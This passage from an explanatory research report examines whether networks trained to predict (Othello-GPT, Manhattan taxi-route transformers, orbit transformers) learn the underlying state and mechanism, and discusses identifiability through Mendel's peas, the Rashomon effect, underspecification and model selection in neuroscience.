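Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks generalised by grouping together boards with the same legal moves. They found that the pretrained transformer scored 0.458 at telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 at telling apart boards with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. On the lattice, all the networks were more likely to confuse two inner positions, where every step is legal, than to confuse an inner position with an end.

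Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. Mamba often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Such errors don't make next-move prediction less accurate at that point in the game, but they can a few moves later, so a perfect predictor of whole games would still have to distinguish the boards in some way.

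It is less clear that the low scores are evidence against the networks having an internal board. Each dataset labels whole boards at random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get different labels as two very different boards. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to treat nearly identical boards alike, which lowers its second score even if it represents every square correctly. This may be why pretraining lowered that score in Othello for all five networks.

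The first score is harder to dismiss, because a fine-tuned network that gives different labels to two sequences leading to the same board must be using something besides the board, such as the order of the moves. But the activations also contain such information, and 100 examples may not be enough for the network to learn to ignore it. The Othello test also covers only the start of the game. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that consist of the same ten moves in different orders and reach the same board, along with the shorter sequences within them.

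Their further experiments gave more favourable results. They fine-tuned the networks to report which player has more discs on the board, in the top half compared with the bottom half, or along the edges. Pretraining improved all five networks on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy on the first task rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. It had clearly learned something useful about the board from pretraining, or at least about how to work out the colours of discs.

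Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks, and cite correlations of up to 0.97, but they omit the signs of the correlations. The correlation for accuracy on the edge task, recalculated from their published scores, is −0.96, so the networks with better combined scores did worse on that task. Much of this negative correlation is due to the RNN without pretraining, which has an extreme combined score and the lowest accuracy, but the correlation remains negative without it.

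Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to using fine-tuning as a test because it can overwrite what the network had learned and can also teach it the property being tested. In their simulations of an exploding star, fine-tuned networks predicted the energy of the gas well even though the original networks had failed to learn how the explosion develops. Their evidence comes from physics rather than Othello, though it includes the planetary orbits on which Vafa and colleagues also used their probe. Behaviour after fine-tuning is still what matters to someone who wants to adapt a network to new tasks.

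### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had already found that a navigation model could predict legal moves without representing the state coherently. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, which learned from random walks over the street map, produced legal turns 99% of the time. But a map reconstructed from its routes was full of streets that don't exist, and its routes became much worse when it was forced to take detours. It also often failed a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. The researchers concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

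Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network after all. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded location to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then turned towards the destination on at least one ride. The evidence for the streets was somewhat weaker. When they activated the network's representation of an intersection and gave the network a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets.

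They trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The network represents 4,516 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. The tests produced many such rides because their destinations were typically 32 moves away, while the training rides started 9 moves from their destinations. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

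This also changes what the test with two routes shows. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, when the network processed the continuation. A taxi would still go the wrong way, but the difference between having the wrong location and failing to continue from the right one matters a great deal for judging what prediction has taught the network.

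The network also represents intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions in its activations. This makes mix-ups less likely to produce illegal turns, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves, as in Othello, and still distinguish the members of each group.

The grouping may partly result from training on one move at a time. On the same taxi data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several turns ahead made its representations of routes with the same possible futures more similar.

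### A board, a bag of rules, or both

If Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict moves, that would explain why adding a fixed vector flips a disc, why the predicted moves fit even impossible boards, and why pretraining helps with counting discs. Rules that derived the legal moves directly from the list of past moves, without representing the board, would explain none of these results.

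A bag of local rules better explains why so many neurons respond to a few squares on a single line. It also fits a network whose first choice is almost always legal but which gives some probability to illegal moves. If each rule needs only part of the board, the network can predict the legal moves correctly even when it represents some discs incorrectly.

These readings conflict only if having a model of the game means having one compact procedure for it. A model can use some local rules to compute the board state and others to derive the legal moves from it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a single network often combines crude rules of thumb with more general mechanisms.

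Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board could be read, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board late in the game, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to use the board and the simpler rules at the same time.

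How well a network follows the rules depends on its training games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 games by expert players, and it chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, the taxi study also tested a network trained on expert games, which could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games cover only a small part of the possible boards, and training on them does not penalise a rule that fails on the rest.

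## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts with and without Newton's law

Two famous theories describe how a planet moves around the sun. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These laws are enough to forecast where a planet will be, but they don't explain why it goes there. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force that pulls the planet towards the sun with strength

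$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's laws don't, such as a spacecraft that fires its engine. A model trained only to forecast positions could rely on either theory.

### A transformer trained on simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues tested a model of orbits by fine-tuning it, as they did with Othello networks. They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets that did not affect one another. The data listed the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate could range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The researchers divided this range into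 7,000 bins, and the transformer predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

The transformer's R-squared on new solar systems was above 0.9999. A high R-squared is easy to get here because planets often move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position has a squared error about 650 times smaller than guessing the average position on its orbit, which gives an R-squared of 0.998 against that guess. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, which is better evidence of its accuracy than the R-squared. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

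### Five formulas from one network

The transformer did poorly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning on labels calculated from the planets' positions, velocities and masses, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for Newton's law directly. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas. One was

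$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

in which the force doesn't even depend on distance. As a comparison, they built a simple model that received the true state and predicted force from the two most similar states in its training data. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples.

They concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The transformer did fail to apply Newton's law, but the five formulas are not evidence that it applied five other laws. All five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If a short formula described that function, the search should have found it each time, as it did for the comparison model. Five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returned whatever happened to suit each sample.

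The comparison model also had an advantage because it received the masses. The transformer saw only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, because a planet twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard but is also twice as hard to move. The planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, and the forces varied in proportion, but the transformer could not infer this variation from the coordinates. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. But the network then had to learn a separate scale for each of 1,000 orbits from two examples, and the effect of distance was comparatively small. On an orbit of average elongation, the force at the closest point is only about 2.5 times the force at the farthest.

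The masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits around each other are in principle enough to calculate both masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

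A model that has learned the law might still fail such a test. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 points in its orbit around a sun, with the force at 10 of them. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied.

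Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the original result to fine-tuning. When they used a linear probe on the unchanged network, the force they recovered followed the inverse-square law. They report correlations above 0.90 for such probes under conditions outside the training range, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and the network came to rely on constants such as mass. One would expect this if the force labels vary more between orbits than along them.

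### Coordinates, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to the transformer's design and proposes three changes.

The first concerns the bins. The transformer learns a list of 768 numbers for each bin. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and used a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its list. The R-squared was 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. Without accurate coordinates, a network can't easily calculate the distances it needs to calculate the force.

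To see what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on simple sine waves with different numbers of bins $V$ and training tokens $D$. The part of the coordinate that the probe missed followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

So doubling the number of bins multiplies the missing part by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the forecasts coarser. Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network x and y as ordinary numbers.

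But the poor map may be only part of the explanation. The original transformer forecast positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must have distinguished nearby bins somehow. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could in principle exist in a nonlinear form, which their probe would miss.

Continuous coordinates create a new problem, which the second change addresses. During training, the network always receives the true past positions. In a long forecast, its own outputs become its inputs, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this because they force every output onto a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the true next position as the target:

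$$L = \sum_i \big\lVert \vec r_{i+1} - f(\vec r_i + \sigma\vec\epsilon_i,\ \ldots,\ \vec r_0 + \sigma\vec\epsilon_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\vec r_i$ is the position at step $i$, $f$ is the network, each $\vec\epsilon_i$ is random, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Training with this noise teaches the network to forecast well even when the past positions it is given are slightly wrong. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins for every size of dataset. Without noise, bins could work better on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found an advantage for bins.

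The third change is a shorter context, which is the number of past positions the network can see. Newton's law makes two positions enough. If the time step $\Delta t$ is small, then

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\,\vec a(t)$$

where $\vec a$ is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something like the acceleration to get the bend right. With 100 positions, it can instead work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it.

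### The better forecaster has the worse record of the force

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated orbits of a single planet, using linear probes for the force and for the ellipse. For the ellipse, they probed for the lengths of its two axes and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach to the sun. The table gives the approximate R-squared of the best probe across all layers.

| Context | Force | Ellipse | Forecast error |
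|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

An R-squared of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about a third of the quantity's standard deviation, while 0.999 leaves only 3%. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Choosing between the two networks by forecast error would therefore select the one that represents the force less precisely.

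Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to noise. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of 1, and observations are 0.2 time units apart. If each coordinate has noise of 0.1, a velocity calculated from two positions is off by about 0.7 in each direction, which makes it nearly useless. A network with 100 positions can average out much of the noise. Without noise, the last two positions would be enough to forecast the next. The advantage of the ellipse therefore depends on the quality of the observations as well as on the motion of planets.

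It is also unclear how far this experiment corrects the earlier one. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, and the force they probed for depends only on the planet's position, so their test didn't involve the unknown masses that made the earlier force test so hard. They also used probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning. Their experiment shows convincingly that context length affects which quantities are easy to read from a network, but it doesn't establish that the original transformer failed because of its bins and long context.

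### Whether an ellipse counts as knowledge of the process

Liu and colleagues count only learning the force as scientific understanding. They describe a network that fits curves to past positions as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That description is unfair, because the network fits ellipses to orbits it has never seen.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a more generous standard, by which a system understands a property of its target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The ellipse easily qualifies, since in the simulations of Liu and colleagues, three numbers (the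 size, elongation and orientation of the orbit) are enough to calculate all 200 coordinates of a planet's path.

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, and thinks deep learning usually falls short of the scientific ideal because what it learns is fragmented and poorly aligned with the natural variables of the system being modeled. By that measure, Newton's law is a greater achievement than the ellipse, because it also covers moons, comets and falling apples. But the ellipse is still a true regularity of the solar system, and people learned it from data long before anyone knew about the force that produces it.

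In this report's terms, the ellipse belongs to the true mapping from past positions to future ones, and the force belongs to the mechanism. An intervention, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit, can change the ellipse without changing the force law. Two observations after the collision, the input to a network with a context of two contains only positions from the new orbit, and the same force law still applies, so its forecasts should recover. The input to a network with a context of 100 still includes 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

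The force-based network has not learned all of Newton's law either. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. The network would still predict a circular orbit, because it learned how force depends on distance for one particular sun and has no input for the sun's mass.

The data-generating process includes the program that simulated the orbits, which makes it less clear whether the original transformer learned about that process. Vafa and colleagues calculated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Newton's law justifies the equation, but a program can solve it without calculating a force. A network that learned the ellipse would be closer to what this program did than one that learned the force. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, simulated the effect of the force step by step. Both methods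 give the same orbits, apart from small numerical errors, so a network could not learn from positions alone which method produced them.

All these tests also require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation of the inductive bias probe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their linear probes. For example, if researchers had looked only for force in the network with a context of 100, they would have found an R-squared of 0.9 and might have concluded that the network had learned physics imperfectly. A second probe, designed by people who knew Kepler's laws, showed that it had learned something else almost perfectly.

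### Physical quantities as extra training targets

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the orbit experiment as a failure to learn Newtonian mechanics, and objects that examining a network after training does not constrain the training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to constrain it. They trained transformers of about the same size as the original on 100,000 single-planet orbits, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate. Some networks also had to output a physical quantity at each step, such as the force. These extra outputs were not used in forecasting, so they could help only by changing what the rest of the network learned. Each network then saw 32 positions on a new orbit and forecast the next 128. The table gives the average squared error over three training runs.

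| Extra target | Squared error (AU²) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.08 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 |
| Force | 4.88 |

A planet's angular momentum is proportional to its mass and to the rate at which the line from the sun sweeps out area, so Kepler's second law makes it constant along an orbit. The averages are too unreliable to show that teaching a network Kepler's physics helps and teaching it Newton's hurts. The average error of 1.08 is mostly due to one bad run with an error of 2.97, while the other two runs had errors of 0.18 and 0.08. The runs with force as the target also varied too much to establish harm, though they show no benefit.

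The result for angular momentum is more reliable. Adding it as an extra training target lowered the error in all five runs, although the median fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. It is less clear that the gain comes from the conservation law. Christou and colleagues also tried a similar quantity that changes along the orbit, and angular momentum gave a lower error than that quantity in only three of five runs. When they gave the networks the velocities and masses as inputs, training on angular momentum lowered the error in only three of five runs. The forecasts also conserved angular momentum much less well on average than those of networks trained without the extra target.

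A planetary network could forecast well even when a linear probe recovered almost nothing about acceleration from its frozen activations. The most accurate network in the three-run comparison, which had an added component that used the bodies' relative positions and movements, had a squared error of 0.063. The acceleration probe's error on this network was 99% of the error from always guessing zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the success of the probes that Internò and colleagues used, though the networks differed in their coordinates and amount of training data.

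Forecasts can also get worse when the estimate of a physical quantity gets better, as Christou and colleagues found with pendulums. From a short series of images, they estimated the ratio of gravity to a pendulum's length, which determines how fast it swings, and then forecast its motion for 400 steps. Correcting the velocities read from the images reduced the average error of this estimate from 21% to 12%, but the typical error in the forecast angle rose from 0.49 to 0.55 radians. This is probably because the less accurate estimate had partly offset other errors, such as mistakes in the pendulum's starting position.

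More generally, forecasting requires both the state and a rule for how it changes, and a probe for the state doesn't test the rule. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They gave a planning program the exact state but added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. A probe for the state still had a perfect R-squared of 1, but predictions several steps ahead got worse, and so did the program's control of the pole.

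Training with physics helped most clearly when the model used the physics to make its forecast. Christou and colleagues compared two networks on simulated video of a pendulum. One repeatedly predicts the features of the next image. The other estimates the angle and velocity from the first two images and then applies learned equations of motion. Over 400 steps, using the equations reduced the typical error in the angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

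Most of that gain doesn't depend on building in a law of energy. In a closely matched comparison, equations that derived the acceleration from a learned energy had an error of 0.21 radians, compared with 0.25 when the acceleration was learned without that constraint. When the researchers made the pendulum 50% longer without changing its appearance, both errors rose to 0.99. Two images are not enough to reveal this change, so the equations still described the pendulum from the training data.

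## Mendel's peas and neural recordings: different mechanisms that predict equally well

A network that sees only a planet's positions cannot learn whether a program calculated them from Kepler's equation or from Newton's law of gravitation. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, uses Gregor Mendel's peas to illustrate the same difficulty, with numbers simple enough to work out by hand.

In the mid-19th century Mendel crossed a line of peas that always had round yellow seeds with a line that always had wrinkled green ones. All the offspring were round and yellow. He then bred these offspring with one another, and the next generation contained round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1.

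Mendel proposed that every plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each at random. A pea is wrinkled only if both its shape factors are of the wrinkled type, and green only if both its colour factors are of the green type. The round yellow offspring of the first cross have one factor of each type for each trait. When they breed with one another, each pea they produce has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of being wrinkled and the same chance of being green. Shape and colour are independent, so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the peas are round and yellow.

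McCormick compares this with a deliberately crude rival mechanism in which nothing passes from parent to offspring. Each pea is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4. This also gives the 9:3:3:1 ratio.

Suppose we have only pooled counts from the second generation, without any record of who was crossed with whom. We can score each mechanism by its cross-entropy, this time in bits (logarithms to base 2). For both it is

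$$-\tfrac{9}{16}\log_2\tfrac{9}{16} - 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}\log_2\tfrac{3}{16} - \tfrac{1}{16}\log_2\tfrac{1}{16} \approx 1.62 \text{ bits per plant}$$

The two mechanisms give the same probability to every possible set of counts, so they remain exactly tied after 6,000 plants or 6 billion.

A test cross can distinguish Mendel's mechanism from its rival. A round yellow plant from the first cross is bred with a wrinkled green plant, which can pass on only wrinkled and green factors. Under Mendel's mechanism, each offspring has an even chance of being round or wrinkled and, independently, an even chance of being yellow or green, so the four types are equally common. The rival still predicts 9:3:3:1. If Mendel is right, the scores are as follows.

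| | Pooled second generation | Test cross |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel's prediction | 9:3:3:1 | 1:1:1:1 |
| Rival's prediction | 9:3:3:1 | 9:3:3:1 |
| Mendel's score | 1.62 bits | 2 bits |
| Rival's score | 1.62 bits | 2.42 bits |

The difference of 0.42 bits per plant adds up to about 10 bits on average after 24 plants, which makes the results about 1,000 times more probable under Mendel's mechanism than under the rival.

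The rival mechanism is easy to refute even without a test cross, because it cannot explain why all the offspring of the first cross were round and yellow. It fits the pooled counts only because they leave out the parents.

### Sixty networks that agree on a wrong answer

McCormick also trained small neural networks to predict an offspring's type from the appearance of its parents. One group of 60 networks, which differed only in their random seeds, trained on just the second generation, whose parents were all round and yellow. For a test cross, the most accurate networks in this group gave round yellow offspring an average probability of nearly one half, when the correct probability is one quarter. Another group also trained on labelled test crosses and other designed crosses, and its best networks gave each type a probability within about one percentage point of a quarter.

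McCormick emphasises how much the networks disagree. The absolute difference between a network and its group's mean, summed over the four probabilities, averaged 0.095 for the best networks in the first group and 0.029 for those in the second. The comparison somewhat favours the second group, because it had trained on this cross.

On the same scale, the first group's mean prediction was at least 0.4 away from the correct answer, several times the distance between a typical network and that mean. Anyone who took agreement among separately trained networks as a sign that they were right would have trusted a badly wrong prediction.

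### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

In general, hidden causes and the process that measures them together determine the distribution of the observations, but many different combinations of the two can produce the same distribution. Suppose an instrument records a hidden quantity $S$ plus noise. The data would be the same if the hidden quantity were $\log S$ and the instrument recorded its exponential plus the same noise. But if a treatment added a fixed amount to the hidden quantity, then, ignoring noise, the readings would shift by a fixed amount in the first case and be multiplied by a fixed factor in the second.

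Now take any two mechanisms that produce the same distribution but imply different answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, to some question. A procedure that sees only the data will output $a_1$ with some probability $p_1$ and $a_2$ with some probability $p_2$, and these are the same whichever mechanism is real. Since $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$,

$$\max(1 - p_1,\; 1 - p_2) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So for at least one of the two mechanisms, the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however large the sample. This is a worst-case limit, and a guess can still be better than a coin toss if outside knowledge makes one mechanism far more plausible than the other.

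According to McCormick, identifying the answer requires some combination of assumptions about the mechanism, assumptions about how the measurements arise, and data from new conditions. Assumptions about measurement can sometimes replace an experiment. McCormick cites a proof that the effect of a treatment can be identified even when a common cause of the treatment and the outcome is unrecorded, if the data include several other variables that reflect this cause and meet certain conditions.

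New data help only if the competing mechanisms predict different results. In the 19th century, many people blamed epidemics on bad air from sewers and swamps. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up sewage often improved health, so both correlations and an intervention supported the theory. But sewage also carries microbes, so removing it should help whether bad air or microbes cause disease. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers needed evidence that separated the effects of smells from those of microbes, such as comparisons between people with different water supplies and, later, laboratory cultures.

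### Inputs that always vary together

The problem gets worse when a model has many inputs that rarely vary independently, because the data then occupy a thin region in the space of possible inputs. McCormick gives a short proof for the extreme case, in which the data lie exactly on a surface. Adding a bump somewhere off the surface to any function that fits the data produces a second function that makes the same prediction for every case that can occur, but a different one at the bump. If the model class is flexible enough to contain both functions, the data provide no evidence for one over the other.

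In one of McCormick's simulations, the target depended on two of 20 inputs:

$$y = \sin(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise had a variance of 0.0025, and $x_2$ was a copy of $x_1$ with a small error (standard deviation 0.15). McCormick trained 22 models of three types, and nearly all reached a mean squared error between about 0.003 and 0.005, close to the noise floor. But when McCormick varied $x_2$ and held the other inputs fixed, the models' predictions diverged markedly.

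The test error barely changes if a model ignores $x_2$ and uses $0.1\,x_1$ in its place. The model would typically be off by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, which adds only about 0.0002 to its mean squared error. But if someone set $x_2$ to 3 while $x_1$ stayed at 0, the model would be off by 0.3. Enough data from this simulation would reveal the mistake, but no amount would if $x_2$ were a perfect copy of $x_1$.

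### Many good models for one dataset

With the pooled peas, there is one best prediction, and only the mechanism behind it is in doubt. In practice, training can also produce many different models that predict about equally well. Breiman made this observation well known in the same paper in which he argued that accurate models give reliable information about nature's mechanism. He called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident.

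Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression that uses 5 of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in two of them and none in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

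Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who begin by specifying a model of how the data arise, because they could not tell which such model had generated the data. But his own experiment shows that the objection applies equally to the neural networks he recommended to them. He suggested combining many competing models, which can make predictions more accurate and stable but doesn't reveal which model is true.

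D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens to such models under new conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their clearest example is an epidemic. If $N$ people live in a town, $S$ of them can still catch the disease and $I$ have it, then

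$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it.

For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ day. The equations predict that 30% of the town will be ill at the peak in the first case, but only 1.5% in the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of $D$ used in the fitting. Epidemiologists therefore also use other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

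D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of variants to represent the same groups. All the models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two populations was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the first was little help in finding a good one for the second.

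Training can be just as arbitrary when the inputs stay the same. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75.9% give or take 0.11 points, yet D'Amour and colleagues found substantial differences in how well such networks performed under distribution shifts. Some of the equally accurate models do better, so high accuracy doesn't require these failures.

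### Valleys that are not there

The same problem can mislead scientists who infer a mechanism from a fitted model. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, studied models of neurons, which communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. They assumed that a hidden quantity sets how often a neuron spikes, and that this quantity moves like a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, pushed around by random jolts. The landscape's shape is a hypothesis about the brain. A single valley means activity fluctuates around one resting state, while two valleys mean it switches between two. The landscape can have any continuous shape, so the model is very flexible, but unlike a neural network it is easy to interpret.

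Genkin and Engel simulated spikes from a known landscape and then trained a model on them. Partway through training, the model's landscape closely matched the true one. Further training added features that the true landscape lacked, but accuracy on held-out spikes hardly changed. The model with the best held-out score had the right landscape for some simulated datasets and false features for others. The held-out spikes are noisy too, so a wrong model can score best by chance.

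More data would solve this problem, unlike the one with the pooled peas. When Genkin and Engel drew new spikes at every step of training, which imitates having unlimited data, they reliably recovered the true landscape. But with realistic amounts of data, choosing the model with the best held-out score was an unreliable way to find it.

Their remedy is to compare models trained on different samples, since real features should appear in every sample and features that come from noise should differ. The same feature may emerge earlier in training on one sample than on another, so they first match the models by complexity, a measure of how much structure the landscape imposes on the hidden quantity's movements. They then find the complexity above which the landscapes stop agreeing, and choose the models at that boundary. In simulations, the chosen models closely matched the truth.

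Genkin and Engel applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. The models with the best held-out scores differed between parts of the data, but the models chosen for consistency each had two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between two states. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* later used the same kind of selection.

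Requiring features to be consistent across samples can eliminate those that come from noise, but not an error that every sample shares. For example, if someone split Mendel's pooled counts in half, the rival mechanism would fit both halves equally well.

### The best-fitting network is often the wrong one

Neuroscientists also rank artificial neural networks as models of human vision by how well the networks predict people's responses. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether such a ranking would find the right network if it were among the candidates. The study used 20 vision networks and 4.5 million judgments from an experiment in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures.

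1. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation of its activations so that pictures with similar activations were those people judged to be similar.
2. They picked one of these adjusted networks and had it generate artificial judgments, with as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial judgments from scratch, without using the transformation from the first step.
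4. They checked whether the network that had generated the judgments was also the best at predicting held-out ones.

They repeated this with each network as the generator and with 30 random samples of pictures. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Judgments used for fitting | How often the generating network came first |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Below 20% |
| About 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

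With ten more candidates, the success rate levelled off near 70% even with 4.2 million judgments. The mistakes were systematic, and one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often ranked first when another had generated the data.

The generating network can in principle reproduce its own judgments, so with unlimited data no rival network should predict them better. But it has to relearn its transformation from noisy answers. Avitan and Golan found that it tended to do worse against its rivals when the original transformation had changed its activations a lot. This is likely because a rival whose activations already resemble the transformed ones has less to learn.

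Allowing only simpler transformations made the right network easier to identify but made the networks' predictions of real human judgments less accurate. Avitan and Golan therefore warn against designing comparisons for accuracy alone. They suggest, among other things, choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree, which applies the logic of the test cross to vision.

The simulation is also easier than the real problem because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate in a real comparison is the human visual system. The exact percentages depend on the choice of networks and on this one task, so they don't apply directly to comparisons with brain recordings.

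### Whether simplicity can decide

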